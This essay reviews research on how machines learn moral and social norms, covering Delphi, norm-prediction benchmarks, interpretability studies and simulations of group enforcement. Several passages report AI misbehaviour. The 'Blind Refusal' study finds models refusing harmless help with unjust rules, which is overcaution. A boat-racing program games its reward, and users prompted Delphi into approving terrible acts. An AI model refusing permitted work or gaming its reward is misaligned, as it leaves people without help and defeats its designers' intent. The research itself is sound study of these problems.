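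Finally, somebody has to choose the ten features. If the list omits what people are responding to, two cases with the same description will get different verdicts, and no rule using only those features will fit both. The verdicts would then be shapeless relative to that list, though perhaps not to a better one.

### Which generalisation the learner prefers

An inductive bias is an assumption that makes a learner prefer one generalisation to others that fit the same examples. Considering only simple rules is a strong inductive bias, and it accounts for the whole drop from 14,256 examples to 280. It can also be the wrong bias, because a learner restricted to one list of conditions that must all hold cannot learn "she has already queued or she is about to faint" from any number of examples.

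The bound changes what one can conclude from Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument. People seem to learn moral words from a modest number of cases and then agree about many new ones, which suggests that the norms are easy to learn for someone with human biases. They might be very hard for a learner with different biases, just as "quus" would come naturally only to a pupil with unusual ones.

McDowell's appeal to a shared form of life also makes good sense in these terms, since a form of life includes people's interests, feelings and sense of what is similar to what. Tsu gives the example of an elderly Chinese man who dresses in colourful costumes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer sees an act of filial piety. A foreigner could watch the dance several times, notice everything the performances had in common, and still not know why they counted as piety, because the foreigner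 lacks the background that makes pleasing one's parents stand out as the relevant feature. For a learner, a shared form of life acts as an inductive bias. It is an open question whether a machine could get the same bias without sharing that form of life.

Some norms are probably easier to learn because people have already simplified them. In *The Snake and the Roundabout*, Kellogg imagines an accident at one of the first roundabouts, before any rule about who goes first. A woman late for church dashes in and a lorry hits her. Her lawyer could cite her spotless driving record and the lorry's cargo of scandalous literature, and the other side could argue that such an experienced driver should have known better. Almost any fact might bear on who was at fault. Once drivers and courts settle on giving way to vehicles already in the roundabout, one feature decides most cases. A machine trained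 on the early disputes would find very little pattern, whereas a few hundred later ones might be enough for it to learn the rule. Kellogg thinks moral generalisations come from this process. That seems most plausible for problems that many people face repeatedly and least plausible for rare dilemmas, for which a developer will also have the fewest examples.

Machines sometimes generalise differently from people after learning from the same examples. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues took image-recognition networks trained on ImageNet and showed them pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another. When a picture showed a cat's shape with an elephant's skin, people called it a cat, while the networks tended to label it an elephant. Shape and texture go together in ordinary photographs, so a rule about either one fitted the training pictures equally well. When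 the researchers trained a network on pictures with altered textures, it came to rely on shape instead.

A machine could learn the wrong pattern from examples of cruelty. Suppose that in nearly all of its examples, the victim protests. "It makes someone suffer for no good reason" and "somebody protests" will then fit the examples almost equally well, and the machine may learn the second. It would then classify most everyday cases as people do, but miss cruelty to a baby, an animal or an employee too frightened to object. A developer could add examples with silent victims, but she would first have to think of the difference between the two patterns.

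Pretraining gives a language model a bias before it sees any labelled moral examples. A model trained on a lot of text about manners is likely to treat "she has already queued" as relevant and the colour of her socks as irrelevant. The argument from counting rules therefore does not imply that such a model needs an impossible number of examples. Only tests can establish whether the model's bias matches people's in unusual cases.

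### Inferring values from behaviour

A machine might instead infer what people value from their behaviour, then act on those values in situations where nobody has given a verdict. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and produces behaviour.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that many rewards fit the same behaviour. Suppose a woman always waits her turn. If she acts on her values, all the machine can conclude is that

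$$R(\text{wait}) \ge R(\text{push in})$$

Rewards of 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the other fit the observed choice, and so do 100 and −5. Even 0 and 0 fit, because someone indifferent between the options could choose either. Ng and Russell therefore added a preference for rewards that make the observed choice clearly better than the alternatives and, among those, for small and simple ones. These preferences are an inductive bias. They exclude the all-zero reward but don't establish that the selected reward is correct.

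Watching her queue in different circumstances would help somewhat, but watching her do so a thousand more times in the same circumstances would add nothing. If she also waits when nobody would notice her pushing in, she is probably not just afraid of being told off. But this inference assumes that she does what serves her values, and people sometimes don't, because they panic, forget or give in to temptation.

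Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped the assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They treat behaviour as the product of a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which is whatever process turns a person's values into actions, whether sensibly or not. If $\pi$ is everything she would do in every situation, an explanation fits when $p(R) = \pi$. For any reward at all, some planner makes it fit. A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation, as scientists often do. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation, and proved that several absurd explanations are almost as simple as any explanation can be:

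- She is perfectly rational, and in each situation she wants to do exactly what she does.
- She always picks the worst option by her own standards, and wants the opposite of what she does.
- She values nothing, and her behaviour just follows a fixed pattern.

Any explanation of a person's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, and the simplest explanations contain hardly anything else. The explanation people would accept probably says more, for instance that she values fairness but jumped a queue because she panicked. Since it separates her values from her mistakes, it is likely to be longer, and a preference for simplicity may count against it.

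The result is less damaging for a machine that only has to predict what people will do or say, because all these explanations make the same predictions. It is a serious problem for a machine that is supposed to help, because under the first explanation it should help the woman do whatever she was going to do anyway, while under the second it should stop her.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a person's values can be inferred only with assumptions that observation alone cannot supply, which they call normative assumptions. People make them all the time. If the woman apologises after pushing in, most of the other customers will take this as a sign that she regards it as a lapse. A machine could learn from text that people usually interpret apologies this way, but somebody still has to decide that it should do the same. A machine that does will help her wait next time, while one that treats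 the apology as another way to avoid a scolding might help her push in when nobody is looking.

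## What models trained on moral judgements have learned

Delphi was an early large-scale test of how much moral judgement a language model can learn from examples. Given a short description of an act, it replied with a verdict, such as that the act was rude. To build it, Liwei Jiang and colleagues took a pretrained language model and trained it further on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Crowdworkers had made these judgements for existing datasets on social norms, short moral stories, and racist and sexist bias. Most of the workers were educated people in the United States, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

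*When to Make Exceptions* reports that models trained in this way scored about 70% to 85% on test examples. Delphi also handled small changes in the details of a situation better than some earlier models, but it was still easy to mislead. Once it was online, users found that adding a phrase such as "if it makes everybody happy" could lead it to approve of terrible acts.

Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that Delphi could not be the oracle its name suggested. Each training example pairs a situation $s$ with an annotator's judgement $j$, and training raises the probability $p(j \mid s)$ that the model gives to such judgements. At best, the model's answers will be distributed much like those in a poll of the same population. Yet Delphi replied "it's wrong" rather than "most of these annotators would call it wrong", which presented a description of people's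 opinions as a verdict.

This objection is about what Delphi's answers mean, not how accurate they are, and labelling them more carefully would partly answer it. An accurate poll of moral judgements could still be useful to a machine that has to get along with people.

### Predicting what people find appropriate

In January 2023, 555 Americans rated how appropriate various behaviours are in various places, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. The survey paired each of 37 behaviours with each of 15 places, which coincidentally also made 555 scenarios. Each person rated 50 of them from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). For *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues asked four language models to estimate the average rating for each scenario. They compared the models' errors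 with how far each person's ratings were from the average.

| Model | Average error (points) | Share of people with a larger error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

People could give only whole numbers. When the researchers rounded GPT-4.5's estimates to whole numbers too, the model still did better than 553 of the 555 people.

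The comparison favours the models because they had to predict the average rating, while people gave their own. Suppose a woman thinks singing on a bus deserves a 6, but knows that most people disapprove and that the average rating is 3. She answers 6, and the study counts this as an error of three points. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference, but argue that people who rate appropriateness are mostly estimating a shared standard. That is plausible for many of these scenarios, but the argument fails where people privately disagree with what they think the norm is, like the ten customers who each secretly tolerate quick questions. A fairer test would ask people to predict the average too, as the researchers suggest.

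They also conclude that statistical learning from text is enough to produce this ability. But developers had also trained these models on human feedback, so the study cannot show how much of the ability came from ordinary text and how much came from raters.

The models tended to make the same mistakes. People rated reading in church 6.4 on average, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also too low. The researchers suggest that the models treated it as private reading during a service, whereas people thought of hymns and scripture. All four models rated kissing at the cinema too high and mumbling there two to three points too low, perhaps because "mumble" usually sounds bad, even though mumbling is the considerate way to talk during a film. Across all scenarios, the correlations between any two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, so averaging several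 models' answers would remove only some of the error.

### Exceptions to a rule

None of the 555 scenarios gives a reason for the behaviour, though exceptions usually depend on one. The queue-jumping experiments show what people take into account. Awad and colleagues asked whether somebody might go to the front, how this would affect the first, middle and last person in line, how much the person cutting in would gain, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same. Answers to the last question correlated most strongly with people's verdicts. The gain to the person cutting in had no detectable effect. It made no difference whether people answered these questions before or after giving their verdicts, perhaps because they had already thought about the consequences.

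*When to Make Exceptions* combines 66 queue cases with 82 about two other rules, one against interfering with a neighbour's property and one that the researchers invented. The invented rule is a summer camp's ban on "cannonballing" into the pool. In some versions the camp bans it because the splashes ruin children's paintings, and in others because the noise distracts the children. A model is unlikely to have read about exceptions to this rule, so it has to work them out from the rule's purpose. When the ban was meant to protect the paintings, only 32% of people would let a small girl jump in if she made a big splash but no noise. When it was meant to prevent noise, 70% would let a child jump in to escape a bee.

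The researchers scored each system by how well its answers matched the majority's. They used a weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises a system for giving the same answer to everything. In exactly half of the queue cases, most people allowed the exception.

| System | Queue cases | All three rules |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Answering at random | 0.45 | 0.49 |
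| Delphi | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| InstructGPT | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| InstructGPT with guiding questions | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Delphi scored the same on the queue cases as a system that always answers "no". In nearly all of its mistakes across the three rules, it judged an acceptable exception to be wrong. So after training on 1.7 million judgements, it had learned that pushing in is wrong but not which circumstances make it acceptable.

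InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, had a similar weakness. When the researchers asked it to explain its verdicts, 79% of its explanations quoted the rule without mentioning the new circumstances. It also did little better than chance at judging whether an act was compatible with the rule's purpose. Its verdicts improved when the prompt took it through questions about what the rule is for, whether the case defeats that purpose, and who would gain or lose. The model evidently had some relevant knowledge that it did not use without these questions, but the improvement was also partly due to the researchers, who had worked out which questions to ask.

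Newer models do better. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 openly available models, and a revision that includes models from 2026 reports a score of 0.72 in English for the three rules together. These models are much smaller than the strongest commercial systems, which could score higher. But the score may overstate the models' ability, because the cases have been public since 2022 and could have been in their training text. Some of the remaining errors may matter little, since the score gives a verdict shared by 55% of people the same weight as one shared by 95%.

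### What researchers find inside the models

A model might judge most ordinary cases as people do while relying on the wrong features, such as the word "morally" in a question or a victim's protests. Researchers have therefore looked at how models represent moral content internally. As a model processes text, it holds a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A particular pattern of change in these numbers is called a direction. If the hidden state moves in one direction whenever a text describes betrayal, for example, that direction may represent betrayal.

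Several of these studies use moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral judgements draw on a small set of distinct concerns. The theory divides them into those that protect individuals (care, fairness and, in later versions, liberty) and those that hold groups together (loyalty, authority and sanctity).

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a simple detector for each of the six concerns on the hidden states of three openly available models and compared the resulting directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The six moral directions averaged 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The models therefore distinguish the concerns but also represent something common to them.

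The directions did not fall into the theory's two groups. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which belong to different groups, and Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the structure reflects the statistics of the training text rather than moral psychology. This is weak evidence against the theory, as Reblitz-Richardson partly acknowledges. Six concerns can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so the predicted grouping would fit best by chance one time in ten, and no result could have met the usual standard of one in twenty. Moral psychology and the statistics of text are also not entirely separate explanations, because people's moral concerns influence what they write.

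Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) reached a conclusion more favourable to the theory in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They derived directions for five of the concerns from short scenarios, then found that these directions also separated Reddit posts that people had labelled with those concerns. Adding a direction to a model's hidden state shifted its moral answers predictably, so the directions are not merely correlated with the answers. Both studies found that models distinguish several moral concerns. They differ mainly over whether these concerns relate to one another as the theory predicts.

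Neither result establishes that the models treat morality as a separate subject. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) tests whether they do, using pairs of short phrases that differ in one respect, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. The difference is moral in some pairs and concerns manners, prudence, taste or evidence in others. Five people who did not know the study's purpose checked the pairs, and 227 pairs passed. The researchers showed these to 14 openly available models, with and without the word "morally" at the end.

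They then looked at attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. Copying a head's output from one version of a phrase into the other shows how much that head contributes to the verdict. The heads that mattered for moral verdicts contributed just as large a share to the other verdicts when the prompt contained "morally" (a ratio of 1.00), and nearly as large a share when it did not (0.90). On 400 longer scenarios from a standard set of ethics questions, removing these heads reduced the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39%, while removing randomly chosen heads reduced it by 1% to 3%.

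These models apparently use the same mechanism to judge a theft and a rude remark. That is closer to the view that people's moral judgement is one use of a general ability to evaluate conduct than to Elliot Turiel's view that children treat morality as a separate domain. However, a language model is poor evidence about how children think. The models can still distinguish between the standards. When Liga and colleagues had models complete a phrase followed by "is a matter of", the models favoured the same standard as people in 81% to 92% of cases.

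Liga and colleagues also examined "features", patterns in the hidden state that a separate program extracts and researchers often interpret as concepts. The features that seemed moral responded mostly to the word "morally" or "ethically" and much less to what the phrase was about. A developer who used such a feature to detect wrongdoing could easily miss a cruel act described in neutral words.

### The same question in another language

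Norms differ between groups, so a model whose verdicts vary with the language of the prompt might be adapting to the people who speak it. Farid and colleagues tested this with dilemmas that speakers of six languages had judged. The models matched the majority verdict best in English, with a score of 0.75, followed by 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. On a separate set of questions judged by Chinese annotators, the models agreed with those annotators slightly more often when prompted in English than in Chinese.

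The models' verdicts therefore changed with the language, but mostly did not move closer to the verdicts of people who speak it. Their explanations changed less. In five of the six languages, the best-performing model's explanations appealed most often to consequences for overall welfare, while in Hindi they appealed most often to duty. Much of the variation looks like the result of models being less competent in languages with less training text.

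Translated questions can also carry over the norms of the place where they were written. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, give the example of a Thanksgiving scenario translated into Korean. They had native speakers check versions of each story adapted to local customs and institutions. They then trained three small models on the models' own correct reasoning in each language, which raised scores on translated versions of the exception cases by a modest amount, about four points out of 100. Scores remained lower in languages with less training text.

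Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested a more specific explanation on six leading models in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali. The explanation is that people who live with corrupt officials may write about bribes and taxes differently from people who trust their government, and models might absorb the difference. When the questions left the state of the institutions unclear, verdicts varied significantly more between languages than they did for private dilemmas. This extra variation disappeared when the questions described the institutions explicitly.

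However, the main planned comparison, between unclear and explicit questions, was not statistically significant. The differences between languages were significantly related to the quality of government where people speak them only when the analysis left out Chinese. The explanation is worth testing again, but these results do not establish it. They do suggest that a company could miss differences that appear when users describe their situation less directly if it checks its model only with plainly worded questions.

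### Whether to teach morality first

Delphi and most similar projects set out to teach machines moral values in particular. In *Morality first?*, Sharadin (2024) argues that there is no good reason for this strategy. Moral values are only one kind of value, and people probably encounter other kinds more often, such as when they find a joke funny, a song beautiful or an argument careless. He finds it odd for developers who want a system that responds to human values in general to begin with one kind and treat the rest as an afterthought. He compares the result to face-recognition systems that performed badly on black faces partly because their training data were not diverse enough, though his argument doesn't depend on the analogy.

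Even if moral mistakes do the most damage, a system won't necessarily learn moral values best by learning them first. A child who had to learn what cruelty is before learning what a joke is would have trouble with affectionate teasing.

Sharadin also argues that, on one philosophical view of value, the strategy distorts what a system learns. He thinks moral values might be impossible to separate cleanly from other values. If so, training on moral labels alone would teach a system a boundary that doesn't exist, and a test using the same kind of labels would not reveal the mistake. For example, a system could score well on "cruel" and "not cruel" while misjudging cases where the answer depends on whether a remark was witty.

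The argument is strongest against Delphi's kind of training, although even Delphi started from a model trained on text about much besides morality. It is weaker against current language models, which are pretrained on jokes, recipes and film reviews long before anyone rates their answers. The finding that models use the same attention heads for moral and other judgements suggests that they do not learn morality separately. Sharadin would point out that later training still focuses on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, all arguably moral virtues. He concludes that developers cannot remain neutral about values, because someone has to decide which kinds of value the training data will cover. That conclusion seems right whatever the order of training.

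### Verdicts, reasons and mistaken majorities

A model that predicts people's average moral verdict may not track the reasons for it, and even one that does may not identify when the average is wrong. The evidence of what models have learned is strongest for prediction, at least for judgements of everyday behaviour in the United States.

The exception cases test whether a model tracks reasons by changing the reason while keeping the rule the same. Another method is to ask the model for its reasons. Chiu and colleagues' *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral cases, for which experts wrote 23,018 criteria that a good analysis should meet, such as identifying one consideration or explaining how two interact. A second expert reviewed each list. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that models' answers met around 60% to 75% of the criteria.

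That figure is hard to interpret because a model may leave out a consideration it failed to recognise or one it treated as too minor to mention. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* therefore also had models write the criteria themselves, as the experts had, which tests more directly what the models recognise. Neither task measures the part of people's judgement that nobody has put into words, since every criterion is something an expert could state.

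A model may also give good reasons that have little to do with its verdict. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified models' explanations of six dilemmas by the stages of moral development that the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg proposed. The explanations in its comparison of reasoning and choice all belonged to the two highest stages, which appeal to social contracts and universal principles. But nearly all the models chose to break the rule in some dilemmas and follow it in others, whichever of the two stages their explanations reached.

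The study treats breaking the rule as the principled choice, which is doubtful because a principled person might well keep a promise or refuse to harm a patient. Still, its results are a reason not to treat a model's sophisticated explanation as evidence of how it reached its verdict. People's explanations can be unreliable in the same way, as the students who condemned Julie and Mark showed. A better check is to remove the stated reason from the case and see whether the verdict changes.

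Training on people's verdicts does not by itself reward a model for recognising that most people are wrong. Suppose 90% of annotators call some practice acceptable, and they are mistaken. The usual training penalty for a judgement is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the model puts a probability $p$ on "acceptable", its average penalty is

$$-0.9\ln p - 0.1\ln(1-p)$$

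This penalty is lowest, at about 0.33, when $p$ is 0.9. A model that matched the dissenters' view by setting $p$ to 0.1 would have a penalty of about 2.08, so training would push it back towards the majority. It might still learn the dissenters' arguments, because they are in the text too, but the penalty does not depend on whether the dissenters are right.

A model may also identify a received rule as wrong without this changing what it does. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested seven model families with requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The models declined 75% of the time, even when the help could not serve a dangerous purpose and their replies discussed why the rule had lost its force. Refusal doesn't prove poor judgement, since a person may think a rule unjust and still decline to help break it. But these models apparently treated the existence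 of a rule as decisive even when their own replies gave reasons not to.

To test whether a model can recognise when the majority is mistaken, researchers need a standard other than the majority's verdict. Experts could supply one, though they may share the majority's mistake. Researchers could also use history, by training a model only on text from before a widely accepted practice lost its support, then checking whether it can identify what was wrong with the practice when most of the people it learned from could not.

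## Learning the norms a group enforces

Language models can predict how people rate familiar behaviour, such as laughing at a job interview, because people have written so much about it. Such writing is less help in a group whose norms are new or local. Somebody who joins an office or an online forum has the same problem, and usually solves it by watching what other members do and what gets them into trouble. Normative competence is the ability to work out from interaction which norms a group enforces, and to follow them. Some researchers think machines need this ability more than a longer list of norms.

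### Norms that depend on enforcement

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast describe a normative order as having two parts: a shared classification of which actions deserve punishment, and an enforcement scheme that makes punishment likely. Through most of history, groups have relied on ordinary members to punish breaches with anything from mild criticism to expulsion. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medieval Iceland, where an official called the lawspeaker declared the rules but private individuals enforced them.

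A bystander who tells off a queue-jumper on her own risks an argument. Speaking up is safer and more likely to work if she expects others to join in, but if she expects them to stay silent, she probably will too. Speaking up together and staying silent can both be equilibria, situations in which nobody gains by changing her own behaviour while everyone else does the same as before. Bicchieri's conditions for a social norm concern what people expect of one another, and fear of punishment is only one reason to comply. Hadfield and Weingast focus mainly on punishment by third parties.

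A group can keep almost any rule in place by enforcing it, so a learner cannot work out the group's norms from general principles. It has to find out what members punish and keep checking, because this may change.

### Contracts with gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing an AI system's objective with a contract. Nobody can write a complete contract, which would specify what a worker receives for every action in every circumstance. "Deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" looks complete, but the buyer doesn't mean to pay for rotten peas, and neither side expects a delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop. People fail to think of some contingencies, decide that others aren't worth the cost of drafting, and leave out what a court couldn't verify.

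Designers who write a reward function face much the same difficulties. OpenAI once rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and the program learned to circle the targets that earned points without finishing the race. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to language models, for which a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible pair of prompt and response.

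The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when part of a job is hard to measure, an employer may do better to weaken the rewards for the part that is easy to measure. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect to teach creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. By the same reasoning, the designers of a self-driving car might weaken its reward for speed so that it does not learn to drive uncooperatively in traffic.

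Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to the alignment problem will need outside help like that which courts and customs give to contracts. Suppose a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase stands in its path. Its reward function doesn't mention vases, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around it, because courts and customs add implied terms to her contract, and she expects to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed if she ignores them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider programming a community's norms into the robot as impossible as writing a complete contract. Even "don't break things" would be the wrong rule if the boxes held equipment that trauma patients urgently needed.

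A present-day language model presumably knows that people mind about vases, but general knowledge won't reveal an implied term that only one workplace recognises.

### Why groups enforce pointless rules

The Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, have elaborate rules about arrows. Men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing them, use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips, ethnographers counted 402 arrows, of which the men used nine. The others mock the one man who makes extra-long arrows with bright feathers, and he does not socialise with the village. A machine that watched the men to learn how to make a working arrow might leave out the smoke and choose any feathers, which would break the group's norms.

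*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) uses this example to introduce what it calls silly rules. A rule is important if one person's compliance directly benefits someone else, and silly if it does not. Silly rules may mean a great deal to the people who follow them. The paper argues that they can also help a group by letting members see easily whether anyone is enforcing rules.

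They tested this in simulated groups of 100 members. In each interaction, one member is a potential victim and another is a bystander. An outsider obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it if not. When the rule is important, the victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 if he doesn't, so members benefit from belonging to the group only if more than half of the bystanders are punishers. When the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses. Punishers lose a small amount each time by showing that they are willing to punish, and members who lose confidence in the group can leave permanently.

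A member who has counted $\alpha$ punishers and $\beta$ non-punishers, including an initial allowance for what she already believed, estimates the share of punishers as

$$p = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

With counts of 30 and 20, her estimate is 0.6, and meeting one non-punisher lowers it only to 0.59. If an upheaval destroys her confidence and leaves counts of 1.2 and 0.8, her estimate is still 0.6, but one non-punisher now lowers it to 0.4, and she might leave a group that still works. If nine interactions in ten concern silly rules, she sees about ten bystanders for each one whose behaviour could hurt her, so she can correct a mistaken impression with little harm to herself.

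The simulations matched this reasoning. After members lost confidence in enforcement, about 75% of the groups in which 90% of interactions concerned silly rules survived 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When the share of punishers had actually dropped to 40%, so that members were better off leaving, groups with many silly rules broke up faster. In stable groups whose members were already confident about enforcement, silly rules only made members worse off, and groups with many of them collapsed quickly when showing willingness to punish was burdensome.

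The benefit depends on the same people punishing every kind of breach. If a village mocks odd feathers but ignores theft, its strictness about feathers is no guide to whether property is safe.

Köster and colleagues found a related benefit in programs that learn by trial and error. Their agents collected berries worth 4 points each. Eating one poisonous kind reduced the value of every later berry to 1 point, but only after 100 steps, so the agents had trouble identifying the cause. In some groups, eating the poisonous kind also gave an agent a mark that the others could see. An agent that punished a marked one gained 15 points, and the marked agent lost 35. In other groups, eating a second, harmless kind also led to a mark. This additional taboo gave agents more practice, so they learned to punish and to comply faster and more reliably, and they did better in the middle stages of learning.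 But the experiment supplied the rules and rewarded agents for punishing the right offenders, so it does not explain how a group would come to agree on the rules or on rewards for enforcing them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a machine that treated all enforced rules alike could make two mistakes. It might expect speeding laws to vary between places as much as dress codes do. And if it could not comply with every rule, it might relax them all equally when it should keep the important ones. But important rules can be hard to tell from silly ones. Köster and colleagues describe a custom in parts of Latin America of adding ash to maize as it cooks. People who do this generally cannot explain it except as tradition, but the ash releases niacin and so prevents pellagra, which can be fatal. A machine that dismissed the custom as a silly rule could do serious harm.

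### Norms as completed patterns

These models assume that people or programs try to maximise a reward. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain norms without that assumption. It compares a person to a language model trained on the products of her culture. On this account, she acts by completing a pattern, in effect asking herself what someone like her would do in her situation.

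On this theory, a convention is behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent and would change if the precedents changed. Behaviour is normative if a conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it and that pattern holds widely among strangers, not just within one family. Sanctions work mainly as information. For example, someone who tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately influences what the friend will expect of the next prime minister, even though the one being criticised will never hear the remark and so is not punished by it.

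Leibo and colleagues also distinguish explicit norms, which people can state, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand in conversation. They suggest that people recall explicit norms from memory, while repetition builds implicit norms into the brain's network, where argument has little effect on them. They compare this with language models, whose behaviour changes more reliably with further training than with a prompt. They cite moral dumbfounding as part of their evidence for implicit norms. This evidence is weaker than it once seemed, because many of the students who condemned Julie and Mark did have reasons.

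They argue that their theory explains everything that reward-based theories do, with fewer assumptions. But a network that can absorb any pattern from a culture could fit almost any behaviour, so the theory's fit with known facts is weak support for it. A stronger test would be to check one of their conjectures, that newcomers to a group will adopt its norms by observing sanctions. If people resemble language models in the relevant way, we might expect a language model to do the same.

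Hadfield helped shape Leibo's theory, so it does not independently confirm hers. An earlier version, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), describes her in its acknowledgements as "absolutely critical for the vast majority of ideas and theory developed here".

### A newcomer that has to guess the rule

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could learn a group's norms by watching and taking part. The newcomer, a small model called Gemma 3 4B, answered difficult multiple-choice questions with two copies of GPT-5 nano and revised its answers over three rounds of debate. Reading the other models' reasoning made its answers more accurate. But those models followed a norm that nobody had told the newcomer, and they shared their reasoning only when its last message had followed the norm too. Otherwise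 they replied "No response." The newcomer only watched at first and took part more often as the questions went on.

Wynn and colleagues used 48 arbitrary norms so that models could not rely on what they had learned in pretraining. One required a lightning-bolt emoji in every message, another required the word "true" exactly twice, and another replaced "and" with the invented word "drendal".

A newcomer that could consult a record of its last ten debates rarely followed the norms, even when the researchers used Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model. Its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. This counts against the conjecture that a pattern-completing newcomer will pick up norms just by observing sanctions. However, the newcomer's instructions never mentioned norms, whereas a person who joins a group usually suspects from the start that it has rules. The instructions said only that if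 others were unwilling to engage, the newcomer should find constructive ways to re-establish dialogue.

The researchers then added a "normative module", a separate step in which a model edits the newcomer's message before sending it. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit makes the message more like the established members' messages without stating a rule.
- Infer + Edit first writes a description of the rule, then applies it.
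- Contrastive also compares the members' messages with newcomer messages that they refused to answer.
- Theory of Mind estimates what each member believes the norm to be and how strongly that member enforces it.

All four helped, but unevenly. Direct Edit did best, with messages following the norm about 61% of the time on average. The choice of model mattered at least as much. Modules that ran on Gemma 4 31B averaged 69%, compared with 36% for Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5 nano. With Infer + Edit, the figures were 63% for Gemma, 6% for Qwen3 and 12% for GPT-5 nano. Success also varied with what the norm required.

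| What the norm required | Average rate of following it |
|---|---|
| Adding a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase | 61% |
| Adding an invented word, or putting one in a set place | about 45% |
| Using a word at least a certain number of times | 42% |
| Controlling the whole message, such as its length | 32% |
| Replacing a word with an invented one | 30% |
| Using a word an exact number of times | 17% |

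These figures are approximate because Wynn and colleagues report different rates for the same norms. The rate for including a tick is 79% in one analysis and 55% in another.

Some failures may come from applying the norm rather than discovering it. A model could work out that every message contains "true" exactly twice and still miscount. Using Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B learned to begin messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time, but managed the equivalent norm with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time, which suggests that even the successes were shallow. The Contrastive module may also have been handicapped because its editing instructions asked for plain text with no special characters, while about a third of the norms required a symbol or an emoji.

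### Copying more than the rule

In a further test, individual members also had habits that nobody enforced. The norm might be to include a smiley face, while one member wrote entirely in lower case. The newcomer should have copied only the smiley face, but models that followed the norm better also copied more of these habits. In one case the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the Theory of Mind module also treated a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as required in every message. Modules that took account of the refusals copied these habits somewhat less.

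Copying everything can be sensible if it has no drawbacks. Suppose a newcomer has noticed four habits and knows that the norm requires at least one of them, which leaves $2^4 - 1 = 15$ possible norms. If it copies all four and gets an answer, it has ruled out none of them. If it drops the star and still gets an answer, 7 remain. If it still gets an answer after also dropping "side", 3 remain, and if it then succeeds without "velmish", the norm must require only the lightning bolt. But each test risks a refusal, and a newcomer that already has access gains little from testing.

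Wynn and colleagues therefore made copying harder. They limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words, told it and its module about the limit, and gave the members long-winded habits such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet. A selective learner would have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm. Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply in nearly all cases, and by more than half for Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model. The researchers infer that the models kept copying. That seems likely, but the drop in performance is indirect evidence, since the sonnets may also have made the norm harder to find.

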